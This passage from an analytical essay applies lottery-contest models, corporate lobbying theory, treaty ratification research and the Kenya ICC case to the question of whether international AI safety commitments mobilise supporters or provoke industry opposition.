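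A textbook lottery contest, which is not Chaudoin's own model, illustrates the same pattern with simple formulas. Political effort is like buying raffle tickets, and the winner decides whether the government complies. The supporters exert effort *e*ₚ and the opponents exert *e*ₒ, so the supporters win with probability *e*ₚ/(*e*ₚ + *e*ₒ). Winning is worth *V*ₚ to the supporters and *V*ₒ to the opponents.

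Each side keeps spending until one more dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings. For the supporters this means

*V*ₚ × *e*ₒ/(*e*ₚ + *e*ₒ)² = 1,

and for the opponents it means

*V*ₒ × *e*ₚ/(*e*ₚ + *e*ₒ)² = 1.

Both can hold only if *e*ₚ/*e*ₒ = *V*ₚ/*V*ₒ, so the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. It follows that

- the supporters' chance of winning is *V*ₚ/(*V*ₚ + *V*ₒ), and
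- the two sides together spend *V*ₚ*V*ₒ/(*V*ₚ + *V*ₒ).

Now suppose a commitment raises the supporters' stake by half, perhaps by persuading them that they have a right to something they had only wished for, while the opponents' stake stays at $10 million. The table shows the result for weak, equal and strong supporters.

| Supporters' stake before the commitment | Supporters' chance, before and after | Opponents' spending, before and after |
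|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 9% → 13% | $0.83 million → $1.13 million |
| $10 million | 50% → 60% | $2.50 million → $2.40 million |
| $100 million | 91% → 94% | $0.83 million → $0.59 million |

The supporters gain ten percentage points when the sides start equally strong, but only three or four when one side is ten times as strong as the other.

The last column shows how the opponents react. When the supporters are weak, the opponents spend over a third more, because they can no longer win cheaply against almost no resistance. The commitment hasn't changed what they stand to lose. When the supporters are already strong, the opponents cut their spending, because their cause is closer to hopeless. So a commitment can cause counter-mobilisation by mobilising a weak compliance group, even if it gives industry no new information. The first case is relevant to AI, where safety groups have far less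 money than the companies they want to restrain.

A commitment will often raise the opponents' stake too. If each side's stake doubles from $10 million to $20 million, total spending doubles from $5 million to $10 million, but the supporters' chance of winning stays at 50%, so compliance is no more likely.

The supporters do worse if the commitment raises their opponents' stake more than their own. If both sides again start with stakes of $10 million, and the supporters' stake rises by half while the opponents' trebles, the supporters' chance of winning falls from 50% to 33%, even though their spending rises from $2.5 million to about $3.3 million. A researcher who counted only the supporters' letters, lawsuits and new campaign staff would correctly report that the commitment had mobilised the compliance group, but would miss that it had made compliance less likely. Attribution therefore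 has to cover both sides' activity.

### Whether the opponents have room to grow

In a comment on the Duck of Minerva post, a reader objected that Chaudoin had chosen the wrong starting point. The reader argued that the comparison should begin before a country joins an institution, when defenders of the status quo are already highly mobilised and groups that want change are not. The defenders can then increase their effort only a little, while the other side can increase its effort a lot, which should on average shift the outcome towards cooperation.

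The post's author accepted the logic but doubted the premise that people defend the status quo as hard as they can even when nobody is challenging it. Many privileged groups in history did more to defend their position once someone challenged them.

Suppose that the opponents in the last lottery contest example, whose stake trebled, can't spend more than the $2.5 million they were already spending. The supporters, whose stake has risen to $15 million, now do best by spending about $3.6 million. Their chance of winning rises to 59%, instead of falling to 33%. The stakes are the same in both versions, so the limit on the opponents' spending accounts for the whole difference.

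Goldstein and Martin's premise raised the same question about AI. The largest developers seem unlikely to be short of money for lobbying. They could still reach a limit if extra money stopped buying influence, for example because they had already lobbied every undecided legislator, or because voters began to punish politicians who took their donations. In that case, researchers would need to measure the effect of the last million dollars spent, which is much harder to observe than total spending.

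The raffle leaves out other things that matter in politics. It treats a dollar from a safety group as equal to a dollar from a company, though a credible scientist may persuade a legislator for less money than an advertising campaign. It also treats each side as a single actor, which overstates the supporters' strength if most of them wait for others to campaign, and the opponents' strength if firms disagree about the rule. Finally, it assumes the government has no preference, though a real ministry might want the commitment to succeed.

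### When the outcome depends on other countries

The contest described so far takes place within one country. Environmental treaties often enter into force only after a minimum number of countries ratify, so a group's incentive to lobby at home depends partly on whether it expects other countries to ratify. Cole, Lake and Zissimos (2026), in *Contesting an International Environmental Agreement*, model this with a lobbying contest between pro- and anti-environmental groups in each country deciding whether to ratify.

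The model builds on the idea of a "parallel contest", which *Contesting an international trade agreement* (2020) applied to trade. In that earlier model, groups for and against trade fight over ratification in each country, and nobody knows beforehand which side will win. The fight also affects the terms that governments negotiate. If this happens in AI, some counter-mobilisation will be hard to detect after an agreement, because negotiators will already have weakened the text to get it past the opponents they expected.

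In the model by Cole and colleagues, campaigners have less reason to fight for ratification at home if they think that enough other countries will ratify anyway. This is a new kind of free riding, different from the one economists usually worry about, in which a country stays out of a treaty and enjoys the cleaner air that others pay for. A high ratification threshold can counter free riding by campaigners, since each country's ratification is then more likely to decide whether the treaty enters into force.

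But a high threshold is risky for a deep agreement, meaning one that requires large changes. Suppose that five countries are deciding separately whether to ratify. If the agreement is shallow, each has a 90% chance of ratifying, and there is a 59% chance that all five will. If it is deep, opponents fight harder and each country's chance falls to 60%. The chance that all five ratify is then only 8%. Lowering the threshold to three raises the deep agreement's chance of entering into force to 68%. (The numbers are an illustration with fixed odds. In the model, the threshold also changes how hard each side lobbies, and so changes the odds themselves.)

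Cole and colleagues find that governments do best to give deeper agreements lower ratification thresholds, accepting fewer participants to offset the domestic resistance that a more ambitious text provokes. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) examines how minimum participation rules can make ratification easier when states are unsure whether others will cooperate. The two arguments are compatible, because a threshold reassures a government that it won't be acting alone, but the treaty may never take effect if the threshold is too high for how ambitious the text is.

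For AI, which countries ratify probably matters more than how many do. American developers can argue that a safety rule would give China the lead, and they would indeed lose more from the rule if Chinese developers ignored it. Safety groups would also gain less, because a dangerous system could still come from abroad. A credible Chinese commitment could therefore shift both stakes in the supporters' favour. If the two sides began the lottery contest with equal stakes, and the supporters' stake then rose by half while the opponents' fell by a third, the supporters' chance of winning would rise from 50% to 69%.

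In June 2026, the Council of Europe's AI treaty still lacked ratifications it needed. Four small European states could supply them without changing what either side expects to gain or lose in Washington.

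## Theory: firms that are both regulated and powerful

Some AI companies may support a commitment that regulates them. A safety rule that costs every developer money can still leave one of them better off if it costs that developer's rivals much more. That developer then has a commercial reason to want the commitment kept, which makes it a compliance group, and a much richer one than any safety organisation. It may also be powerful enough to decide what the rule says.

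### Four strategies

Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, links a firm's strategy in environmental politics to whether a policy would benefit or harm the firm and how much pressure for regulation the firm perceives. Depending on the combination, the firm tends to oppose the policy, hedge, support it or not participate. Meckling examines this idea using the creation of the EU's carbon market and describes hedging as increasingly common.

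A firm that expects to lose from a rule has reason to oppose it if it thinks opposition can succeed. If it thinks some rule is coming anyway, it may do better to hedge by accepting the principle and pressing for a version that is cheaper to comply with. A firm that expects to gain has reason to support the rule, but may stay out of politics if nobody is seriously proposing one.

Frontier developers can rarely stay out of rule-making, since any rule about the most capable models affects them. But they can also shape the rules from inside by helping to write the standards, tests and definitions. This differs from hedging, in which a firm bargains with the people who draft the rules, because here the firm is one of the drafters.

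| Strategy | What the developer does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose | Lobbies to stop the rule | It expects to lose from the rule and thinks it can prevent it |
| Support | Lobbies for the rule | Its rivals would pay much more, or it has a compliant product to sell |
| Hedge | Accepts a rule in principle and presses for a weaker one | It expects to lose but thinks that some rule is coming |
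| Shape from inside | Helps to write the standards and tests | Officials need its expertise, and a lot depends on the details |

Stricter rules elsewhere can change a developer's choice. If testing a model costs $50 million and the EU already requires it, a matching American rule would cost a developer that sells in Europe almost nothing extra, because it could reuse the results. A rival that sells only in the United States would pay the full $50 million. *Global regulatory agreements and corporations* (Moehlecke 2021) notes a related idea from earlier research, that large multinationals prefer one strict rule to many different ones.

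Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, gives a reason to doubt that multinationals always want the same rules everywhere. A firm that buys its inputs abroad can gain when a domestic rule raises costs for competitors that buy theirs at home. A developer that rents computing power overseas might similarly welcome a rule that made American data centres more expensive, and would then want other countries not to adopt the same rule.

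Expected public pressure mainly affects whether a firm thinks it can stop a rule. After a serious AI accident, a developer that had planned to defeat a testing law might hedge instead. The law would still cost it just as much, so it could go back to opposing the law once the public lost interest.

### Two developers and one safety rule

In Kennard's model, two firms offer a policymaker campaign contributions that depend on how strict a rule she chooses. The policymaker weighs the money against her own view of the right policy. The firms then compete for customers, and the rule raises one firm's costs more than the other's.

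Suppose that developers A and B sell equivalent AI subscriptions and, for simplicity, have no running costs. The monthly price in dollars is 100 minus the number of subscriptions sold, in millions. Without a rule, each developer sells 33.3 million subscriptions at about $33 and earns $1,111 million a month. If a safety rule adds *c*ₐ to A's cost per subscription and *c*ᵦ to B's, A's monthly profit in millions of dollars becomes

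(100 − 2*c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ)²/9.

The rule therefore raises A's profit only if *c*ᵦ is more than twice *c*ₐ. A's own cost reduces what it earns on every subscription, but B's cost makes B sell fewer, which raises the price and leaves more customers for A.

| Cost per subscription | A's monthly profit | B's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $1,111 million | $1,111 million |
| A pays $3, B pays $5 | $1,089 million | $961 million |
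| A pays $3, B pays $12 | $1,248 million | $693 million |

A has the lower cost under both versions of the rule, but supporting it is commercially rational only when B pays $12.

B still has more at stake, since it loses $418 million a month while A gains $137 million. In the lottery contest from the previous section, A would beat B only 25% of the time. But A would be a valuable ally for a safety group with a stake of $10 million, whose chance of beating B would rise from 2% to 26% if the two acted as one side.

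Kennard also finds that making compliance cheaper for the less prepared firm can weaken regulation. If the government subsidises B's tests so that the rule costs B $5 instead of $12, B still loses from the rule, but now A does too, and the rule has no commercial supporters left. Free testing for developers that are behind might be fair, but it could turn a safety rule's richest supporter against it.

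Domestic firms are less likely to support a rule if it exempts their foreign competitors. In Kennard's model, a domestic firm gains if its domestic rivals' extra costs add up to more than *N* times its own, where *N* is the number of firms in the market, including exempt foreign ones. Suppose again that A pays $3 and B pays $12. If one exempt Chinese developer sells in the same market, *N* is 3 and A still gains, because 12 is more than 9. With two exempt developers A breaks even, and with three it loses. If a treaty imposed a $12 cost on the Chinese developers as well, A would gain again. This is another reason Chinese participation could change American lobbying.

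The evidence comes from a 2009 bill to create an American carbon market, which passed the House of Representatives and stalled in the Senate. Kennard estimated competitors' costs from how many of them were in areas that relied on coal for electricity or had coal reserves. A firm whose competitors' costs were one standard deviation above average was about 70% more likely than the base rate to lobby for the bill, although few firms lobbied for it. The firm's own location made little measurable difference, which fits the idea that relative costs matter more than absolute ones. Kennard warns that the results are purely correlational.

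Xcel Energy and other Colorado utilities opposed a renewable energy standard that the state's voters approved in 2004. Xcel then found that the standard burdened competitors with older natural gas plants much more than it burdened Xcel, and in 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter one.

A firm may also want a rule but not lobby for it. In Kennard's model, as the policymaker's own interest in regulation approaches zero, the supporting firm's contribution does too, while the opposing firm keeps contributing to make sure the policymaker doesn't change position. Under a government hostile to AI regulation, public lobbying could therefore make the industry look more united against regulation than it is.

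### Selling the compliant product

A rule can also help a firm by forcing customers to replace an old product with one that the firm sells. DuPont's support for limits on ozone-depleting chemicals is the usual example. In a draft paper for a 2021 seminar, Moehlecke looks for the same effect in three treaties on hazardous chemicals.

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 bans or restricts persistent organic pollutants, which remain in the environment for years and build up in living tissue. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 requires prior informed consent for trade in certain chemicals, and the Basel Convention of 1989 covers the disposal of hazardous waste. Only the Stockholm Convention creates demand for replacements, because it removes products from the market. Moehlecke therefore predicts that governments will adopt it fastest, even though it is the strictest of the three.

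The data fit this prediction. Across 190 countries, governments signed and ratified the Stockholm Convention faster than the other two. Countries with more chemical patents relative to GDP also tended to join the three treaties sooner. The estimated link was much larger for signature than for ratification, where it was only weakly significant. The two estimates are hard to compare because countries can sign a treaty only for a limited period. Moehlecke suggests that companies may find it easier to influence the executive, which can sign a treaty alone, than everyone involved in ratification. If so, a similar gap could appear with the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which has many signatures and few ratifications.

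Moehlecke also searched American securities filings and found 37 companies that mentioned the Stockholm Convention. Of the 17 that gave a clear view, seven called it an opportunity or positive factor and ten called it a risk or cost. Dow Chemical, which held 20.9% of its industry's patents, supported the treaty. Momentive Performance Materials, which held 0.6% in the same industry, warned that restrictions could reduce its sales.

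This evidence supports the theory less than it first appears to. Dow said in its filing that the treaty did not require it to phase out any current product, so it may have supported the treaty because complying would cost it little, not because it expected to profit from replacements. Two of the seven companies that saw an opportunity held 0.1% or less of their industry's patents. Moehlecke also lists ten of the chemicals that the treaty covered from the start. For all ten, the patent had expired and the United States had imposed a restriction or ban before the treaty existed. Moehlecke acknowledges that the theory needs a closer study of the markets for substitutes.

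A testing rule for AI would create a weaker version of this incentive, because a rival could keep selling its model once the model passed. A rule that barred models above a certain risk level until they had specific safeguards would be closer to a chemical ban. A developer that already had the safeguards could sell its model while its rivals waited.

Companies may support one international agreement and resist another. *Transnational Corporate Interests and Global Environmental Governance* examines why the agricultural industry accepted the phase-out of persistent pollutants but was reluctant to accept strict rules on trade in genetically modified organisms. Many of the firms were involved in both pesticides and biotechnology. An AI developer could likewise support incident reporting but oppose a limit on computing power, so describing it as "pro-regulation" would not be very informative.

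### Three sources of business power

Money and organisation are the most visible sources of these firms' power. Frontier developers can afford lawyers, economists and lobbyists, and they are few enough to coordinate when they agree. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, describes government lawyers as hopelessly outgunned when they try to apply existing laws, such as antitrust, to technology companies. AI firms' political spending adds to this advantage.

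The state's dependence on investment gives companies influence even when they don't lobby. Officials who want data centres and tax revenue will anticipate what might drive a developer away. Chesterman argues that most states outside the EU have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or pushing innovation elsewhere. A company can also openly threaten to leave. In 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI's chief executive had warned the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming rules. The EU adopted the AI Act the next year and OpenAI stayed, so governments shouldn't take every such warning at face value.

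This dependence is stronger when a government treats its developers as national assets. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) documents how companies and officials use competition with China as an argument against regulation. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri argues that leads in AI are too brief to justify giving up safety rules, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. But a narrow gap could also make officials more anxious about slowing down.

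Control of technical information may be the hardest source of power for a government to counter. The developer knows how it trained a model, what the tests found and how much a safeguard would cost, and regulators mostly have to ask the developer for this information. Governments also have trouble building expertise. Chesterman reports that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates go into industry, up from about 20% two decades ago. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent that much on its AI laboratory DeepMind alone.

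Developers gain further influence by writing safety standards. A legislature that wants to turn the Seoul commitments into law will probably start from the companies' own frameworks, which lets companies influence the definitions before anyone else sees a draft.

Governments are also customers of AI developers. A ministry that relies on a developer's models has a reason to oppose a rule that would take them out of service, and the developer can raise its concerns with officials who already need its help. But a government that buys a lot can also demand tests in its contracts without waiting for a treaty.

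Companies lose some of this power when they disagree. If one developer claims that a test is impossible and another has already run it, officials need not take the claim on trust. Moehlecke argues that firms that profit from a rule can help enforce it, much as non-governmental organisations do in Dai's theory. A rival's engineers might recognise an implausible safety report that a regulator would accept.

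### Regulatory capture and sincere support

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. On this view, developer A wants the safety rule because it would hurt B.

This matters even if the rule reduces risk. Suppose both versions in the earlier example make AI equally safe. Consumers would pay $36 a month under the version that costs B $5, and about $38 under the version that costs B $12. A opposes the cheaper version and supports the more expensive one. If A helps to write the standard, it could bring about the more expensive version by making its own testing method compulsory. Kennard adds that regulation can deter new firms from entering a market, which gives established firms another reason to support it.

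Moehlecke cites experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), who found that voluntary standards can dissuade people from demanding stricter public rules if enough companies take part. Moehlecke argues that companies may value the flexibility of such standards at first, then want formal rules once they know they can comply. The Seoul commitments could therefore delay legislation for a few years and later become the model for it.

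But a firm can profit from a rule and also believe in it. Suppose that A's founders worried about catastrophic risk, so they spent heavily on safety research before anyone required it, and compliance now costs A less than B as a result. A would lobby the same way whether its managers cared about safety, market share or both, so we can't infer their motives from a correlation like Kennard's.

A developer's support for a rule would be better evidence of sincerity if the rule cost it more than its rivals, or if the support continued after the rivals had caught up. By this standard, Xcel's change of position looks commercial, because it came after the company discovered its advantage. Motive helps predict how long support will last. A safety group that relies on A should expect to lose A's help when B's costs fall, unless A has other reasons to keep supporting the rule.

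### Strong lobbies and the decision to sign

*Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Marchiori, Dietz and Tavoni, 2017) shows that a powerful business lobby can make a government more willing to join an agreement. In the paper's model, each country has a business lobby that benefits from emissions and an environmental lobby that wants to reduce them. Governments first decide whether to join an agreement. The lobbies then offer contributions that depend on how much the country emits, and each government considers both the money and public welfare.

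Joining a treaty commits a government to deeper cuts than it would otherwise make. The business lobby will therefore pay more to soften them, and a government that cares about contributions joins partly to receive this money. Suppose strict AI rules would cost developers $50 million if their country joined a treaty, while the rules outside it would cost $5 million. Developers would have far more reason to pay for concessions after their government joined.

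The effect can be large. Without lobbying, the model's equations imply that only three countries will stay in the agreement, however many exist. With lobbying, every country joins if governments value a dollar of contributions as much as a dollar of public welfare and the business lobby represents at least 62% of the benefits from emissions.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Governments commit to joining before the lobbies make their offers, so the lobbying concerns only how much to emit.
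- Each government can extract the most that each lobby is willing to pay.
- Countries are identical, and each extra tonne of emissions does the same damage.
- Members of the agreement choose their emissions together.

A larger agreement also doesn't always mean lower total emissions. Members emit less than they would outside it, but a strong business lobby pushes up emissions in every country. When governments start to care more about lobbies' contributions, total emissions fall only if the number of countries is not too large. If the lobbies can make their offers before governments decide whether to join, the main result reverses, and a strong business lobby makes the agreement smaller and total emissions higher.

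The surprising result would apply only if AI companies lobbied late. Late lobbying is more likely with a vague treaty, which gives many of them little reason to act until their own government drafts a law. But a vague treaty also does little to commit a government to strict rules, so companies have less to buy their way out of. A precise treaty would create the commitment but alert companies before ratification. Frontier developers already watch AI policy closely, so the ordinary result, in which a strong lobby discourages governments from joining, seems more likely for them.

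The model also leaves out the harm delay could do, which is the main concern of *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026). Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. One is the growing political and economic power of AI companies. Their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect large personal rewards from it, so Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint. They could also use their AI systems to persuade the public. Barnett thinks this influence would make it harder to overcome society's dependence on AI and states' reluctance to accept international inspections.

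Barnett nonetheless classifies company influence as reversible. Public opinion could also turn against the companies if AI destroys jobs or criminals misuse it. The argument that time is running out rests mainly on technical trends. AI chips are spreading to places where governments may not be able to track them, and developers are learning to train models across many small sites. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, it may be impossible to prove that every copy has been deleted.

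Even so, company influence could do lasting damage by delaying action while these trends continue. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a factor of 10, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 100 in two years. If developers delayed a limit on computing power for those two years and then lost the political fight completely, inspectors would still have to look for groups of 100 chips instead of 10,000.

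## What statistical studies and experiments show

Governments comply with most of the treaties they join. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars took this as good news and argued that treaties should rely more on advice and technical help than on punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that a good record of compliance proves much less than it seems to.

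"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses an analogy to show why high compliance with treaties can be misleading. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets matter. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras that rehearse less may choose easier music. Governments also choose which commitments to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so high compliance may reflect easy commitments.

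The selection problem is that a treaty's members may behave well because they would have done so anyway, or because the negotiators asked for very little. Suppose that 60 countries could join a treaty requiring safety tests for AI models, that 40 of them would require tests without it, and that the treaty changes what only two countries do.

| | Would require tests anyway | Would not | Require tests after the treaty |
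|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 36 | 4 | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Stayed out | 4 | 16 | 4 of 20 (20%) |

The treaty changed the outcome in two of its 40 member countries, an effect of five percentage points. Attributing the whole gap between the two rows to the treaty would overstate its effect as 75 points.

The Seoul commitments raise the same difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks in 2023, so the frameworks they had after the summit are weak evidence that the commitments mattered.

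Downs and colleagues would judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it changes what states would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% consider cutting them by equal amounts. Deeper cuts benefit both countries, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. A 5% cut is sustainable if each country would respond to cheating by abandoning the deal for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and for cuts beyond about 37%, even the threat of permanently ending cooperation does not prevent cheating.

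A treaty that made developers withhold profitable models would demand much more of governments than shallow treaties do, so their good record of keeping shallow treaties is a poor guide to whether they would keep this one. With no international body to punish violations, much of the pressure to comply would have to come from compliance groups, and their opponents would have unusually large stakes.

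Researchers have since tried several ways to address the selection problem. Some estimate how likely each country was to ratify and how it would have behaved with and without ratifying. This requires a variable that affects ratification but has no separate effect on behaviour, and such variables are scarce. Others compare a country with its own past, which removes lasting differences between countries but can't separate the effect of a treaty from that of a new government that ratifies it and would have reformed anyway. Experiments avoid the problem by randomly choosing who hears about a commitment, but researchers can't randomly assign treaties to countries.

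### Human rights treaties

Simmons combines statistical analysis with case studies and concludes that ratifying human rights treaties improves practices on average. The improvement extends to civil and political rights, women's rights, children's rights and protection from torture, and is largest in the middle group of countries. It is not immediate or consistent, because a coup, a civil war or an election can bring in leaders with other priorities.

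This is good evidence against the view that treaties never change anything, but weaker evidence that they work by mobilising people. Better practices after ratification could come through any of Simmons's three channels, and the agenda channel needs no mobilisation. Other researchers have found no improvement after ratification, and some have linked ratification to worse repression.

Another group of political scientists studied dissent itself, using monthly data on 147 countries from 1990 to 2004. They used Reuters news reports to identify the months in which a domestic group took hostile action against the state, from peaceful protests to riots. They then estimated how likely such action was in countries inside and outside the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and how likely it would have been if each country had made the opposite choice about joining. To account for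 the fact that countries choose whether to join, they assumed that the number of international organisations a country belongs to affects whether it ratifies but not whether its people protest.

Ratification made dissent more likely only where the leader was secure in office and the courts were weak. Where courts were effective, the researchers detected no effect. They argue that a secure leader with weak courts can repress opponents freely, so even a small new risk of lawsuits gives protesters more room to act. Effective courts already restrain the leader, so the treaty adds little.

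The finding doesn't transfer easily to AI. American safety campaigners already have courts to protect them from arrest, and a treaty on model testing would not offer that protection anyway. The measure also includes dissent on every subject, so a march over food prices counts as much as one against torture. But one risk the researchers identify applies more widely. A treaty that encourages dissent also gives the government a new reason to suppress it. In human rights, the government is often the main opponent of compliance.

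### Lobbying over environmental treaties and laws

Environmental policy is a closer match for AI because organised industries stand to lose from it. Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022), in *The Participation Dilemma*, survey the statistical research on why countries ratify environmental treaties. One study they review found that countries with more environmental organisations were more likely to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty in which rich countries agreed to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Countries with stronger industrial lobbies were less likely to ratify it, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. A later study of 258 environmental agreements also found that environmental lobbying made ratification more likely, while industry lobbying had no significant effect. The result held when the researchers changed how they measured lobbying.

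This result appears to support the domestic constituency mechanism, but there are two reasons for caution. First, a country with many environmental organisations probably also has many voters who care about the environment, and their votes might explain ratification without any lobbying. Second, industry may exert its influence before or after ratification. Bellelli and colleagues report the suggestion that industrial groups prefer to target implementation, which comes after ratification. Industrial groups may also have won concessions earlier, during negotiations.

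The survey includes some evidence on Goldstein and Martin's worry that precise, binding rules mobilise opponents. In a study of 200 agreements, tighter obligations reduced participation, but stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. In a study of 55 agreements, those with precise targets attracted more ratifications. So precision may do less harm than Goldstein and Martin feared, at least up to ratification. But negotiators may write precise targets mainly when they already expect support, which is the selection problem again.

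Countries are also less likely to ratify treaties if their constitutions require a supermajority in parliament. In the United States, a treaty that goes to the Senate needs two-thirds of the votes, so 34 of the 100 senators can defeat it. An AI developer might persuade that many even if it could never persuade half the Senate.

Ratification is only one step towards compliance, so evidence on domestic laws is also useful. *Does climate advocacy matter?* (2022) combines data on national climate laws adopted between 1997 and 2016 with data on the mobilisation of more than 4,000 organisations. The supporters include green businesses as well as campaigners, and the opponents come from fossil fuel and energy-intensive industries. Governments adopted more climate laws where more supporters mobilised. Opponents weakened this effect but could rarely block new laws.

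The result is encouraging for compliance groups, but it reflects how many laws were adopted, not how strict they were. A law that creates an advisory committee may count as much as one that taxes carbon, and an opponent that can't stop a law can still try to weaken its provisions. Supporters may also mobilise because their government is already planning to act. An early version of the study measured mobilisation by attendance at climate conferences, which would miss a coal company that lobbied a minister but didn't attend.

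*Group Competition and Climate Policy Outcomes*, a doctoral dissertation, is less optimistic about opponents. It links a strong fossil fuel industry to weaker climate policy, and finds that countries with strong climate policies almost never have both high fossil fuel production and high income from oil. The two studies are compatible if industry has more influence over what a law requires than over whether it passes. If AI follows the same pattern, counting AI laws would make compliance groups look more successful than they are.

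### Do commitments create organised opposition?

The studies so far treat the opponents' strength as given. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions* (Furuta and Bromley, 2025) examines where opponents come from. It lists 548 non-profit organisations that resist climate action or cast doubt on the need for it, including think tanks, foundations and trade associations, but not companies. They are spread across 51 countries, and 350 of them are American.

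Furuta and Bromley found that, across more than 160 countries between 1990 and 2018, those with more international environmental agreements in force were more likely to have an opposing organisation. Each additional agreement was associated with about 4% higher odds, after controlling for income, democracy and other factors. The age of the environment ministry, the number of domestic environmental groups and the number of climate laws also predicted opposition. With all four measures combined, the predicted probability of having an opposing organisation rose from under 20% in the least committed countries to 50% in the most committed.

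One organisation on the list, Friends of Science, passes the second test of attribution because it invoked the commitment. It formed in Canada in 2002 to challenge, among other things, the "destructive economic impacts inherent in the politically inspired Kyoto Protocol". A think tank that has not signed a pledge can attack it more openly than a signatory company can.

Economic interests explained less of the opposition than one might expect. Countries with higher oil income were less likely to have an opposing organisation, and emissions per person had no consistent effect. Furuta and Bromley argue that opposition is partly cultural, because official commitments give people with different grievances a common enemy. If so, an AI treaty could provoke groups with no financial stake in AI, such as libertarians who distrust international bodies. But the data do not include companies, which may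 exaggerate the role of culture. The government of an oil state may already agree with the industry, so there is no need to found a think tank to persuade it.

Furuta and Bromley also could not find out when each organisation began to oppose climate action, so they used its founding year, and treated any founded before 1990 as starting in 1990. As a result, 25 of the 51 countries already have an opponent in the first year of the data. Agreements that came into force later can't have created those organisations, though they may have made them more active.

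A bigger problem is that membership of trade and human rights treaties also predicted climate opposition, though a treaty against torture seems unlikely to provoke climate sceptics. Countries with close international ties and an active civil society may simply join more treaties and have more organisations of every kind. Furuta and Bromley control for international ties with an index, and the link with environmental agreements remains, but an index is unlikely to capture everything these countries have in common. Their results are therefore consistent with counter-mobilisation but do not establish it.

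### Kenya and the International Criminal Court

Chaudoin used Kenya to test his claim that signals work best when the sides are evenly matched. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for atrocities that their own countries have failed to prosecute, had charged two leading Kenyan politicians.

After Kenya's disputed presidential election of 2007, attackers killed about 1,100 people and drove more than 600,000 from their homes, as Dancy, Dutton and colleagues (2019) recount in *What Determines Perceptions of Bias toward the International Criminal Court?* The government never created the special tribunal that an official commission had recommended. In December 2010 the ICC's prosecutor named six suspects, including Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, who had allegedly organised violence on opposite sides. The two rivals then formed an alliance and won the 2013 election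 for president and deputy president. During the campaign, they presented the court as a Western intrusion, attacked civil society groups that supported it, and told voters that "a vote for us is a vote of no confidence in the ICC".

In the 2013 draft that Duck of Minerva describes, Chaudoin compared Kenyatta's estimated vote share in each region with what polls from before the charges would have predicted. Kenyatta's vote share barely changed in regions where his support had been very strong or very weak. In regions where it had been moderate, he seems to have lost a considerable number of votes because of the charges. Chaudoin's *Replication data* (2018) for the published article cover 2010 to 2012, so they stop before election day.

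The contest model predicts this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. A politician with 5% support in a region has few votes to lose there. Regions with moderate support may also have been more ethnically mixed, and some voters there may have disliked the alliance with Ruto more than the charges. Dancy and colleagues also cite research that does not fit the model. In that research, support among Kenyatta's own ethnic group, the Kikuyu, fell from 94% in 2007 to 83% in 2013, though the comparison is imperfect because Kenyatta was not a presidential candidate in 2007.

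Chaudoin may be right that the court gained support in moderate regions, where the contest was close, but the charges also helped to produce the alliance that won the national election. Researchers who looked only at those regions would have counted Kenya as a success for the domestic constituency mechanism.

Polls suggest that the campaign did more than the charges to turn Kenyans against the court. In mid-2010, close to 70% wanted the suspects tried in The Hague. In October 2012, nearly two years after the prosecutor had named the suspects, a Gallup poll still found 70% support for the ICC, according to The Global Observatory's *Why Kenyans Voted For ICC-Indicted Candidates* (2013). By mid-2013, after the campaign, support had fallen to 39%. The polls did not all ask the same question, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

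In the October poll, 22% of respondents intended to vote for Kenyatta and 15% for Ruto, against 29% for their main opponent, Raila Odinga. Together the two suspects had 37%, and 70% of respondents supported the ICC, so at least 7% must have supported both the court and a man it had charged. In a 2013 exit poll of 6,000 voters, only 3% named the ICC as the issue that had influenced them most. People can sincerely support an institution and still vote on other issues, so polls that find support for AI safety are limited evidence of how people will vote.

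Personal experience of violence also seems to affect people's views of the court. In a 2015 survey of 507 Kenyans, Dancy and colleagues found that people from the same ethnic groups as Kenyatta and Ruto were more likely to call the court biased against Africa. Those who had witnessed or suffered the violence of 2007 were much less likely to, even if they shared a suspect's ethnicity. The survey was conducted only once, after the campaign, so it can't show how anyone's opinion changed. Still, it suggests that an industry campaign might be less likely to win over people harmed by an AI system than people who had only read about the danger.

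The case against Kenyatta ended in December 2014 and the case against Ruto in April 2016, both without a conviction. The prosecutor's office accused the Kenyan government of bribing, intimidating and killing witnesses, while critics blamed the prosecutor's own mistakes for the outcome. If the accusation is correct, winning office gave opponents of compliance ways to resist that they had lacked as candidates.

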